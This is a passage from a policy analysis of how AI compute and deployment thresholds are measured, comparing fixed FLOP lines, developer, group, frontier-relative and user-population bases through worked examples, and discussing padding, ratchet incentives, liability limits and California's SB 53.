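# Choosing the base against which AI compute and deployment thresholds are measured

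## What a compute or deployment threshold is measured against

A compute threshold is a cutoff in a law, company policy or draft treaty that sorts AI models, or the companies behind them, by how much computing power they use. A deployment threshold sorts them by how widely a model is used, such as by its number of users or sales. Lawmakers favour thresholds because a number is quick to check, often before anyone knows how dangerous a particular model is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity gets closer scrutiny.

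The *base* of a threshold is the quantity a rule measures against. It is a fixed figure in some rules and the denominator in limits stated as a share. For example, "no more than 20%" has no meaning until the drafters specify what the 20% is a share of.

### The kinds of compute

People use *compute* to mean both the amount of arithmetic in a job and the speed at which a stock of chips can do arithmetic. The amount is measured in *FLOP*, short for floating-point operations. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train one model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a thousand such chips would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs would take longer because they do not keep their chips at the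 rated speed.

Analysts express the speed of a mixed stock of chips in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts each chip by dividing its rated 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. An Amazon Trainium2, rated at 1,299 trillion, counts as about two-thirds of an H100. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the amount of compute used to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, H100-equivalents correspond to the car's speed.

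A *developer*, meaning the legal entity that trains a model, uses its chips for several activities at once. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large and general body of data. In post-training, the developer refines the model on narrower data or by reinforcement learning. The developer also runs research experiments, such as testing new algorithms, training small test models, and making and filtering data. *Inference* means running a trained model. Internal inference is use by the developer's own staff and automated systems, and *external inference* is when the developer runs the model for customers.

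*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they use their chips. It defines *capabilities research compute* as all compute that goes into making models more capable, including training, experiments, data work and the internal inference that supports them. Safety research is separate. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), safety research covers work on making models pursue their developers' goals, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them.

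The categories overlap. The same model, on the same chips, can write code for a paying customer in the morning and generate training data for its successor in the afternoon. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* separates the two uses because growth in inference for customers may undermine rules based on training compute, while growth in inference during training could, at the extreme, become a form of self-improvement. None of the training-compute regimes surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches a duty to either kind of inference.

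There is no agreement on what counts as "training compute". Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU AI Act also counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the language models they knew of. Their figures are from 2024, and they accept that post-training can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

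### Trigger, cap and floor

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes thresholds by metric and by function. Classified by function, compute rules take three forms.

A *trigger* is a threshold above which a rule starts to apply to a model or a company. Most thresholds in force today are triggers. Heim and Koessler think they should be used this way, as an initial filter, with closer tests then used to decide what safeguards a model needs.

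A *cap* is a threshold that an activity may not exceed. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, describes a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that has both a cap and a trigger. It would ban training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP and require anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP to declare it and get approval. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and the four that give figures set the training cap between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

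A *floor* is a minimum amount of compute that a developer must use for a given purpose. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives example floors of 70% of a developer's compute for external inference and 25% for safety research whose results the developer publishes. Together they leave 5% for everything else, so the two floors tightly cap capabilities research.

A limit is *binding* when it forces a developer to do less than it otherwise would, or more if the limit is a floor. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives the example of a 10% cap on compute for AI research and development. Such a cap binds a developer that would otherwise use 60% but not one that would use 8%. A trigger can bind only through the duties it sets off. If the duty is to file a report, the developer can file it and still train the model it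 had planned.

### What to count, against what, and for whom

Whoever drafts a compute or deployment threshold must decide what to count, what to measure it against, and whose activity to add up. Each decision can change whether a company meets the threshold, even if the company does nothing differently.

In Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosure, the share of an imaginary company's compute that goes to capabilities research depends on what is counted. Capabilities research takes 64% of the total. Another 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training, and including it raises the share to 66%. Idle chips make up 7% of the total, and if a regulator left them out of the denominator, the 66% would become 71%.

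Safety research's share of compute is just as easy to misread. In the illustration, research without significant effects on capabilities is 4% of all compute but about 6% of research compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. The estimate rests on best-effort labels for a single week. Even if it were exact, it would not be directly comparable to the AI Futures Project's 25% floor, which is a share of all the developer's compute.

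Whose activity counts toward a threshold depends partly on company law. A company's *affiliates* are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. A developer and its affiliates together form a *corporate group*. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab get most of their compute from their parents, which also run advertising systems on AI chips, and Epoch AI has not found a clean way to separate out each lab's share. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that, under a new American rule on rented chips, suppliers of chips to a foreign data centre need a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute. Under the rule, Chinese companies include firms whose ultimate parents are Chinese.

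Adding up a corporate group's compute does not settle how to treat rented chips, which much of the industry uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% interval: 1.25 to 2.19 million), and that Anthropic was using over a million. Cloud companies own virtually all of those chips, so a rule that covered only the chips a developer owns would leave out nearly everything either company uses. Counting affiliates' chips would not fix this, because a cloud company does not become a developer's affiliate just by renting hardware to it. It is also unclear whether to count the compute for models that cloud companies host and sell under their own arrangements with the developer. Including or excluding it may shift the estimates by 10 to 25%.

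The unit can also be smaller than a company. A developer may release several models that differ only by a little fine-tuning, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) raises the option of regulating the developer or the whole "model family" to avoid duplicate obligations.

### The candidate bases

Seven bases either recur in laws and proposals or follow naturally from them. Some examples below are hypothetical because not every base is used in an established rule.

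- A fixed number. The EU AI Act has a trigger at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and a US executive order, since revoked, had one at 10^26. Such a figure stays where it is until someone amends it, while the compute in large training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.
- The developer's own compute or revenue. Lifland's 10% cap is a share of the developer's compute. A revenue version might oblige a developer to spend 2% of its annual sales on safety research.
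- The corporate group's compute or revenue. The same 2% could apply to the sales of the parent and all its subsidiaries. Group revenue can also serve as the measure of size, as with the $500 million line in California's SB 53, which a developer reaches together with its affiliates; the dollar figure is then fixed and revenue is what regulators count.
- The developer's previous model. A regulator could demand fresh tests whenever a new model takes more than four times the training compute of the last one. The AI Futures Project has a relative of this idea that works by age: a company could use a model for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
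- The original model that someone modifies. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, came close. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have produced a new covered model in the eyes of the law. That was still a fixed number. With the original as the base, the line would lie at a fraction, perhaps a third, of the compute that trained the original.
- The largest run in the world. A *frontier-relative threshold* might cover every model whose training took at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run to date. It can also compare capabilities. Koessler and colleagues note that an official definition of frontier AI once referred to "today's most advanced models" and later dropped "today's", so that the frontier moves as models improve.
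- A population of users. A rule could apply once a tenth of a country's inhabitants use a model. Heim and Koessler suggest combining user numbers with training compute to catch the most widely used models, though the number of users is unknown before release.

### One developer on ten lines

Suppose a developer called Wren belongs to Marlow, a retail and advertising group. Wren has trained a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP; its previous model took 8 × 10^24. Wren uses 100,000 H100-equivalents, 60,000 of them for capabilities research, and has revenue of $120 million a year. The whole group, including Wren, uses 600,000 H100-equivalents and has revenue of $9 billion a year. No other company in the group does capabilities research. Wren's app has 30 million users in a market of 450 million people. Wren also sells a modified version of another company's model. The original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train,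 and Wren used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to modify it. The largest training run in the world took 10^27 FLOP.

| Base | Line | Wren's figure | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, lower | 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Above |
| Fixed number, higher | 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Below |
| Developer's revenue | $500 million | $120 million | Below |
| Group's revenue | $500 million | $9 billion | Above |
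| Developer's compute | 20% for capabilities research | 60% | Above |
| Group's compute | 20% for capabilities research | 10% | Below |
| Previous model | 4 times its training compute | 5 times | Above |
| Original model | One-third of its training compute | 2% | Below |
| Largest run in the world | One-tenth of its training compute | 4% | Below |
| Population | 10% of inhabitants | About 7% | Below |

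The two group rows show that using the whole group as the base can make a threshold stricter or looser. Marlow's revenue makes Wren large enough for a trigger that it would otherwise escape. But including Marlow's chips keeps Wren under a cap that it would otherwise break, because the advertising systems enlarge the denominator and the same 60,000 H100-equivalents fall from 60% to 10%. The population row also depends on what is counted. If Marlow's shopping sites also run on Wren's model and bring it to 200 million people, a regulator who includes those sites gets 44%.

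The consequences of exceeding a threshold also differ greatly from row to row. Above the 10^25 trigger, Wren may have to file some paperwork with the authorities. Above the 20% cap on its own compute, it would have to move 40,000 H100-equivalents to other work or enlarge its fleet. Yet Wren's training run and research programme, the activities a regulator would worry about, are identical in all ten rows. Which bases make a limit constrain those activities rather than only appear to?

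## When a limit binds under each base

Wren's position changed from row to row because each base put the line in a different place. A short model shows when such a change affects how much risky work a developer does. Let *x* be the compute that a developer uses for risky work, *s* the share that a rule permits, and *B* the base. The rule is:

*x* ≤ *sB*

Without the rule, the developer would use some amount *d*, so the rule binds only if *d* is larger than *sB*.

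It helps to compare the base with the developer's own stock of chips, its fleet *F*. If the developer would put a fraction *u* of its fleet into risky work, then *d* = *uF*, and the rule binds when:

*u* / *s* > *B* / *F*

The left side is the size of the cut if the base is the developer's own fleet, and the right side is the ratio of the base to that fleet. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company goes from 66% of compute before pacing to 20% after, which is a 3.3-fold cut. A cap of that size binds as long as the base is less than 3.3 times the fleet.

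The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative, and capabilities research represents risky work. The examples assume that a regulator can measure both *x* and *B*, which may be hard in practice. A limit set as a fixed number fits the same formula, with a constant in place of *sB*.

### Growth undoes a cut in share

A developer with 100 units of compute would like to put 66 of them into capabilities research. A 20% cap holds it to 20. If the fleet triples every year, the permitted amount triples too, and it gets back to 66 units after:

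*T* = ln(*u*/*s*) / ln *g* = ln 3.3 / ln 3 ≈ 1.09 years

Here *g* is the factor by which the fleet grows each year. The developer's research compute returns to its pre-cap level after about 13 months and continues to triple each year. Growing from 66 units to 198 takes a year with or without the cap, so the cap delays growth by about 13 months but doesn't change its rate.

The delay depends heavily on *g*. Using spending figures to mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would make the delay 18 months. It also expected growth to slow, because every tenfold increase in compute seemed to add about a year between planning a project and deploying the result. At 1.5-fold a year, the delay would be almost three years. A share cap therefore gives the longest delay when compute is growing slowly, which is when a regulator needs it least.

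A developer can expand its research compute by buying chips or by reassigning chips that serve customers, and a share cap stops only the second. This could matter for a while, because Epoch AI thought that leading labs might raise training compute fivefold a year for another year or two, faster than their fleets grew, by giving training a larger fraction of their chips. But a developer that already devotes 66% of its fleet to research can gain at most another 1.5-fold by reassigning the rest.

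The developer can also move compute around within research. felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, estimates that the final training run uses only about 10% of all research compute. At that share, the largest run takes 6.6 of the developer's 66 units. After the cut to 20 units, the developer could still do a run of the same size by dropping some experiments and giving the run a third of the remaining research compute. A cap on total research compute therefore need not shrink the largest model, at least at first. felipecalerof would add a separate cap on individual training runs as a backstop.

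A regulator who wants slower growth, not just a delay, has to lower the permitted share every year or use an absolute limit. The main instrument in felipecalerof's proposal is an absolute limit, a hard cap on total research compute with a progressive tax below it. Such a cap could rise slowly. The table compares the options for the same developer, whose fleet triples every year.

| Units of compute | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
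|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Research with no limit | 66 | 198 | 594 | 1,782 |
| Research under a 20% share cap | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 |
| Research under a fixed cap | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Research under a cap that rises by half each year | 20 | 30 | 45 | 67.5 |

To reproduce the last row with a share cap, the regulator would have to halve the share every year, to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%.

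Absolute caps also have a drawback. If the government lifted the fixed cap in year 3, the developer could immediately raise its research compute 89-fold, whereas lifting the share cap would allow a 3.3-fold jump in any year. felipecalerof calls the progress in chips and algorithms that builds up behind a limit an *overhang*. A large overhang makes the limit harder to enforce, because forbidden capabilities become cheaper to reach and anyone who breaks the rule gains more. Raising the cap slowly reduces the overhang.

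A delay in compute also differs from a delay in capability. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that a lab loses less ground from a cut in compute than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes multiplicatively more compute. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American labs' roughly 16-fold compute advantage over Chinese labs should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. At the same rate, a 3.3-fold cut would set a developer back by five or six months. This conversion is rough, and the loss could be larger if the experiments the developer could no longer run would have produced better algorithms.

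The AI Futures Project proposes limits on shares, but it also worries about them because it expects most of the extra time from a constant share to come at fairly low levels of capability. It would rather have that time later, when haste is more dangerous and more capable AI systems could help with safety research. For example, if a cap makes all progress take twice as long, a stage that would have lasted two years gains two years, while a later stage that automated research has shortened to two months gains only two months.

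Limits on speed avoid this problem because they aren't measured against a base that can grow. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Dario Amodei has floated a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build a more advanced successor. The wait would apply to every generation, so four generations at 90 days each would add nearly a year of delay. If generations came faster, the waits would come more often.

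### Lab or group

Suppose a lab with 100 units of compute belongs to a corporate group with 500, including the lab's own. A 20% cap allows the lab 20 units of research if the base is the lab's fleet, but 100, all the compute it has, if the base is the group's fleet. Under the group base, *B*/*F* is 5 and *u*/*s* is only 3.3, so by the condition above the cap does not bind. The lab could raise its research from 66 units to 100 and still comply.

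A revenue trigger works the other way round, as it did for Wren. Whatever the group adds counts toward the trigger's threshold, whereas under a share cap it enlarges the denominator and loosens the limit. A drafter who writes "including affiliates" into both kinds of rule, hoping to close loopholes, will close one in the trigger but open one in the cap.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes triggers that Anthropic proposed in June 2026. They would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Only AI revenue counts toward the $500 million, so a parent company's grocery sales would make no difference. ChinaTalk describes an American rule on rented chips that a Chinese company cannot escape by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The limit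 is a fixed number of chips, so the parent's other chips do not raise it.

A share divides an activity by a base, and a drafter has to decide which companies to count in each. Suppose the lab does 66 units of research and a sister company in the same group does another 30.

| Research counted | Base | Share | Under a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's | Lab's fleet | 66 of 100 (66%) | Above |
| Lab's | Group's fleet | 66 of 500 (13%) | Below |
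| Lab's and sister's | Lab's fleet | 96 of 100 (96%) | Above |
| Lab's and sister's | Group's fleet | 96 of 500 (19%) | Below |

The two mixed rows make little sense. Dividing the lab's research by the group's fleet lowers the percentage by including chips whose research hasn't been counted. Dividing the group's research by the lab's fleet raises it by counting research done on chips outside the base, and the result could exceed 100%. The regulator should therefore measure the activity and the base across the same companies.

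Drafters must still choose between the two consistent rows, and each has a weakness. If the rule covers only the lab, the lab can move 46 units of research onto its sister's chips. It then reports 20%, although the group does as much research as before. If the rule covers the whole group, moving research doesn't change the share, but advertising systems and other unrelated work dilute it until the cap stops binding. To avoid both problems, the rule could count research anywhere in the group but include in the base only the chips of the parts of the group that work on advanced AI. If the sister's research team has just the 30 units it uses, the share is 96 of 130, or 74%. The drafters would then have to define those parts, and a group would have an incentive to assign them as many chips as it could.

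### Large and small fleets

Even if every developer is a separate company, a uniform percentage cap permits very different amounts of research compute. Under a 20% cap, a developer with a million chips may use 200,000 of them for research, while a rival with 50,000 chips may use 10,000. The larger developer's allowance is four times the rival's entire fleet.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what causes the harm. Heim and Koessler defend absolute training compute as a sign of risk by citing scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's errors shrink as its training compute grows. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capabilities, which someone could misuse. A more capable model will probably also have more users, who rely on it more heavily, so a failure does more damage. None of this depends on whether the training run used 5% or 50% of the compute the developer owned.

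Size also affects who reaches new capabilities first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* argues that cheaper and more efficient compute lets more developers reach any given level of performance, and lets each developer reach a higher level than before. This may let the biggest spenders pioneer new capabilities and stay ahead even as older ones spread, according to the paper. If the worst surprises come from capabilities that nobody has seen before, the 200,000 chips are a greater concern than the 10,000. The same applies to the gap between countries. Given ChinaTalk's 16-fold difference, an American lab could limit research to 20% of its compute and still use over three times as much for research as a Chinese lab has in total.

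The burden of complying, however, does depend on the share. If both developers would otherwise devote 66% of their chips to research, the 20% cap makes each give up about 70% of its research programme. An absolute cap of 100,000 chips would not affect the smaller developer, which wants only 33,000, but would cut the larger one's research by 85%. Heim and Koessler cite a related advantage of fixed compute triggers. Because the cost of compute rises in proportion to its amount, a high trigger applies mostly to developers who can afford to comply.

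A merger can raise the limit on a single research programme under a percentage cap, but not under an absolute cap per company. Suppose two developers have 500,000 chips each. Under a 20% cap, each may use 100,000 for research. If they merge, the combined company may put 200,000 into one programme without acquiring any more chips. The merger doubles the largest programme allowed but leaves the industry's total research compute unchanged, so it increases the permitted danger if harm depends on the size of the largest programme, but not if harm depends on the total. An absolute cap would stay the same for the merged company, though separate companies could still add programmes below it.

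### Padding the base

A developer can raise its research allowance without waiting for growth or a merger, by adding compute for other uses. If research is capped at 20% of the fleet, a developer with 100 units may use 20 for research. If it adds 100 units that only serve customers, the base becomes 200 and the allowance doubles to 40.

Under a cap of *s*, each extra unit of research requires 1/*s* − 1 units of other work, which is four units at 20% and nineteen at 5%. The AI Futures Project's pair of floors would require at least fourteen of those nineteen to serve outside customers and at least five to go to openly published safety research. Padding requires much more other work as the permitted share falls, which is a point in favour of very low shares.

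Still, adding those hundred units may cost the developer nothing, because serving customers brings in revenue. A company with a popular product will add them whether or not a cap exists, and its research allowance will grow as a result. Padding and ordinary growth raise the allowance in the same way, so a regulator could not easily tell deliberate padding from business success.

The limit therefore depends on which chips count toward the total. The idle chips in Dean and Larsen's total include spare machines and new racks that have not started work. If a legal cap used the same total, a developer could raise its allowance with hardware that it never switches on. It would gain even more by padding the total with work that secretly helps research. The AI Futures Project describes an outside company that buys access to a model, generates training data with it, and sells the graded results back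 to the developer. The chips involved would count as customer service even though their output goes into the next model. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data.

A regulator could block padding by taking customer service out of the base. If capabilities research were capped at 20% of all research compute, gaining a million users would not loosen the cap. Relabelling ordinary work as safety research would, so the dispute would shift to the definition of safety. A regulator could also freeze the base at a past date, such as each developer's fleet on 1 January 2026, so that later purchases add nothing to the allowance. But a frozen base is a fixed number that differs from firm to firm. It would reward firms that were large on that date and give a company founded a week later a base of zero.

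### Bases that move with the largest run or the last model

Under a frontier-relative threshold, one developer's training run can change whether the law covers another developer. Suppose a law sets its threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far, which took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold is then 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a developer whose model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP is well above it. If the leading developer then trains a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the other developer falls out of the law's scope, even though its model and users have not changed.

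That might be right if society had adapted to models of the older size. Heim and Koessler give several reasons why a threshold might have to rise: experience may show that the models above it pose little risk, cheaper compute may bring in small developers who would find the duties a burden, and institutions may get better at handling attacks and failures. The main reason to lower it is that better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. A threshold tied to the largest run to date doesn't respond to any of these changes. It rises whenever the leader uses more compute for a run, and it can't fall because the record can't shrink.

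As a trigger, the one-tenth line at least always covers the leader, but it would be an odd cap because the leader would have to train below a tenth of its own record. A frontier-relative cap makes more sense as a multiple, such as "no run more than twice the size of the largest so far". Each run at that limit would double the limit, so ten in succession would allow a roughly thousandfold increase, at a speed that depended on how often developers trained. To control the pace, the rule would also have to restrict how often the cap could rise, for instance to one doubling a year.

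A base that resets with every model has a similar weakness. Under the rule that requires new tests when a model uses more than four times the previous model's compute, a developer could train models with 10^25, 3 × 10^25, 9 × 10^25, 2.7 × 10^26 and 8.1 × 10^26 FLOP without triggering new tests, even though the last used 81 times as much compute as the first. Drafters can fix this by measuring each model against the last one tested. If the first model was tested, the third would need new tests because it used nine times as much compute. The developer could still skip tests for every other model, but no untested model could use more than four times the compute of the last tested one.

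When a base depends on a developer's own past, the developer also has a reason to change its behaviour now. Economists know this effect from Soviet planning. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, describes how planners raised a factory's later targets if it met or beat the current one, so the manager had less reason to make an effort. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, formally modelled an enterprise that plans over many periods and weighs the reward for doing better today against the tougher targets that will follow.

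A safety floor based on past compute use would work like the factory's target. If putting 10% of its compute into safety research this year means a developer must put in at least 10% next year, it has a reason to put in only 6% this year. The rule could therefore reduce the safety research it is meant to protect.

Caps create the opposite incentive. Suppose next year's research allowance is twice what the developer uses this year. Each unit of research this year is then worth its immediate value plus the discounted value of two more permitted units next year. A developer that needs only 50 units might use 60, because that raises next year's allowance from 100 to 120. A limit meant to slow research would then speed it up for a time. This effect disappears if the developer does not expect the future cap to bind.

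How strongly real organisations respond is less certain. In the laboratory experiments in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), the ratchet effect was substantial when firms and workers had no outside competition and nearly vanished when the experimenters introduced it. This gives a regulator little reassurance, because a developer can hardly choose another government unless it is willing to move. Evidence from inside companies also needs some care, because the tests in earlier studies can indicate an effect on managers' incentives when there is none, as *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows.

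### Developers that cannot pay for the harm

All the bases so far measure what a developer does or how large it is. Its resources also matter because they limit how much it can pay in damages after an accident. Economists and lawyers call someone *judgment proof* if they cannot pay the full damages a court awards against them. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this affects behaviour. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 exactly like one with a liability of $30,000, because they lose everything either way. His larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

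For example, the utility's plant might have a 1% chance of an accident that costs $10 billion, and bring in a profit of $20 million. The expected harm is $100 million, so society would be better off without the plant. But the utility can lose at most the $100 million it owns, which makes its expected payment only $1 million, so it builds the plant. It also has too little reason to be careful. A safeguard that costs $5 million and halves the chance of an accident would spare society $50 million in expected harm, but the utility leaves it out because it would save only $500,000.

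Shavell separates doing too much of a dangerous activity from taking too little care in doing it, because the remedies differ. The problem with care is less severe under a negligence rule, which frees anyone who took proper care from liability, than under strict liability, which applies however careful they were. If the utility has $600 million in assets, a $5 million safeguard reduces its expected payment under strict liability from $6 million to $3 million, so the safeguard is still not worth buying. Under a negligence rule, the same safeguard removes the whole $6 million, so the utility buys it even though its assets are a small fraction of the possible harm. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that the comparison between the two rules also depends on whether care requires money or only effort.

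Up to a point, this means that a regulator should let richer developers take more risk. If a developer's assets cover the damage it might do, the threat of liability gives it a reason to weigh that damage properly, and the regulator can leave more to its judgment. Using assets as the base, and letting permitted risk rise in proportion to them, would bring the possible harm into line with the developer's ability to pay.

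This reasoning supports a base of assets rather than compute. As the first section described, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. A developer can therefore have the use of an enormous fleet while owning little property that a court could seize. A cap on its research as a share of its compute would give it a large allowance because it can do a great deal of harm, regardless of its ability to pay for that harm.

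Group bases have the same difficulty. If permitted risk rises with the whole group's resources, the group should have to pay for accidents, but company law normally shields a parent from its subsidiary's debts. One of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to parties such as the parent, which works to the extent that they have assets at stake and can control the one who causes the harm. Without that step, the subsidiary would be allowed risk based on the whole group's resources but be liable only up to its own assets.

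The argument also fails for very large disasters. If an AI accident could do $10 trillion of damage, a developer worth $10 billion would face a thousandth of the loss and one worth $1 trillion would face a tenth. The richer developer has a better incentive to prevent the accident, but still far from a sufficient one, and it probably has more compute that could cause one. Every developer is judgment proof for harms of that size, so wealth is a poor reason to permit more risk.

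A regulator could instead require a minimum level of assets from anyone who wants to do dangerous work. Shavell objects that this shuts out some people who ought to be allowed in. A chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, while its expected loss is only about $100,000 because accidents are rare. Someone who could pay the $100,000 but not $2 million would be shut out. Shavell (2005) restates the trade-off in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, saying that such requirements can improve decisions about risk but may keep out some parties with low assets who should take part. In AI, those kept out would be small companies and university groups.

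Compulsory insurance is a more lenient requirement. A developer with few assets rarely buys enough cover voluntarily. A person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to bear. If the law makes them buy the cover, the premium equals the expected harm, and they will go ahead only with activities that are worth that price. But the insurer must be able to observe how careful the client is. If it can't, the premium doesn't depend on care, and in Shavell's model the fully insured client takes none. Insurers of AI developers would find care especially hard to observe, since much of it consists of how staff test and supervise models.

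Direct safety rules do not require an insurer's judgment, but Shavell notes that they deal with only one of the two failings. A company that follows the rules has taken the required care, yet it may still do too much of the activity because it does not pay for the expected harm. A cap on compute acts on that second failing only if it binds, which depends on the choice of base.

### Why anyone would want a relative base

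There are decent reasons to use relative bases despite the many ways around them, starting with fairness between firms. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, ask that policy not systematically disadvantage more cautious labs. A cap on research at 20% of a developer's own compute meets this test fairly well, because a developer already at 20% has nothing to change and one at 66% must cut back. The choice of relative base matters, because an order to cut research by 70% from last year's level would fail the test. If each developer had 100 units of compute, the cautious one would drop from 20 units of research to 6, while the other would still have about 20.

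A uniform share is also hard for a government to use against a particular company. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown based on compute would apply equally to all frontier companies, whereas risk assessments involve judgments that officials could bias against a company they dislike. Quotas for individual firms would be open to the same abuse. A single absolute cap would avoid this problem, but it might restrict only one or two leading companies, which would almost certainly say the government had targeted them.

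Another advantage of a share is that it lasts longer than a fixed number, which someone has to keep revising as chips and algorithms improve. Anthropic's proposal for triggers includes a review at least once a year, according to The Decoder, and an eventual move from compute to capabilities, since the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall. A 20% share divides a developer's effort the same way in 2026 and 2030, even if no legislature amends it. It also keeps the overhang small. But it can't hold risk at a particular level because, as in the growth example, the research behind the share can triple while the share stays the same.

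A regulator who wants some of the benefits of each limit can set both and apply whichever is lower. With a limit of 20% of a developer's chips and an absolute cap of 100,000 chips, the percentage limit binds on developers with fewer than 500,000 chips and the absolute cap binds on larger ones. Small firms could not use all their chips for research, and the largest could not raise their limit by adding chips. The absolute cap would still need revision, as it would on its own.

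Finally, rivals may find a share easier to agree on. It preserves their order: if one developer has twice the compute of another before the deal, it may do twice the research afterwards. They need to negotiate only one percentage. They may not even have to reveal how many chips they have, as Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure consists of percentages. (The drawback is that an outsider who sees only percentages cannot tell whether research compute has tripled.)

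Preserving the order appeals mainly to whoever is ahead. A smaller developer would do better under an absolute cap, which holds the leader back and gives others room to catch up. China would have the same reason to prefer an absolute cap in talks with the United States. Leaders don't always favour shares, however. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki called for common limits that no developer would cross until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, so they would apply to the model itself rather than to a share of anyone's resources. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea.

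Competitors who agree on either sort of limit may run into antitrust law in the United States. Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that enforcers could treat a deal between labs to slow down as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. The firm therefore considers government involvement and possible new legislative exemptions important.

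## What AI laws use as the base

The thresholds in frontier AI statutes in the United States and the European Union are nearly all fixed numbers. Crossing one triggers duties, mainly to assess risks, publish documents and report accidents. None of these statutes caps the compute that a developer may use for research. The few real caps on shares are in American export controls, where they govern which countries chips go to.

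### California's two tests

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law, as reproduced in the AGORA collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

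Developers that pass only the compute test have fairly light duties. They must publish a short report with each new frontier model, with details such as its release date and intended uses, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers that also pass the revenue test must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, by default every three months.

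Because the revenue test uses last year's figures, it lags behind a fast-growing company. A start-up that earns $90 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of resources. SB 53 describes the companies intended for the upper tier as "well-resourced", but a lab with $3 billion from investors and no revenue could train a model far above 10^26 FLOP and have only the lighter duties.

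The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. If a model takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model. It would fall below the threshold if the legislature had counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler would.

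The law is less clear about companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a start-up takes a model that another developer trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10^23 FLOP. The start-up's version is a frontier model because its total training compute is above the threshold. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the start-up used only 1/2,000 as much as the original developer. On that reading, the start-up has no duties.

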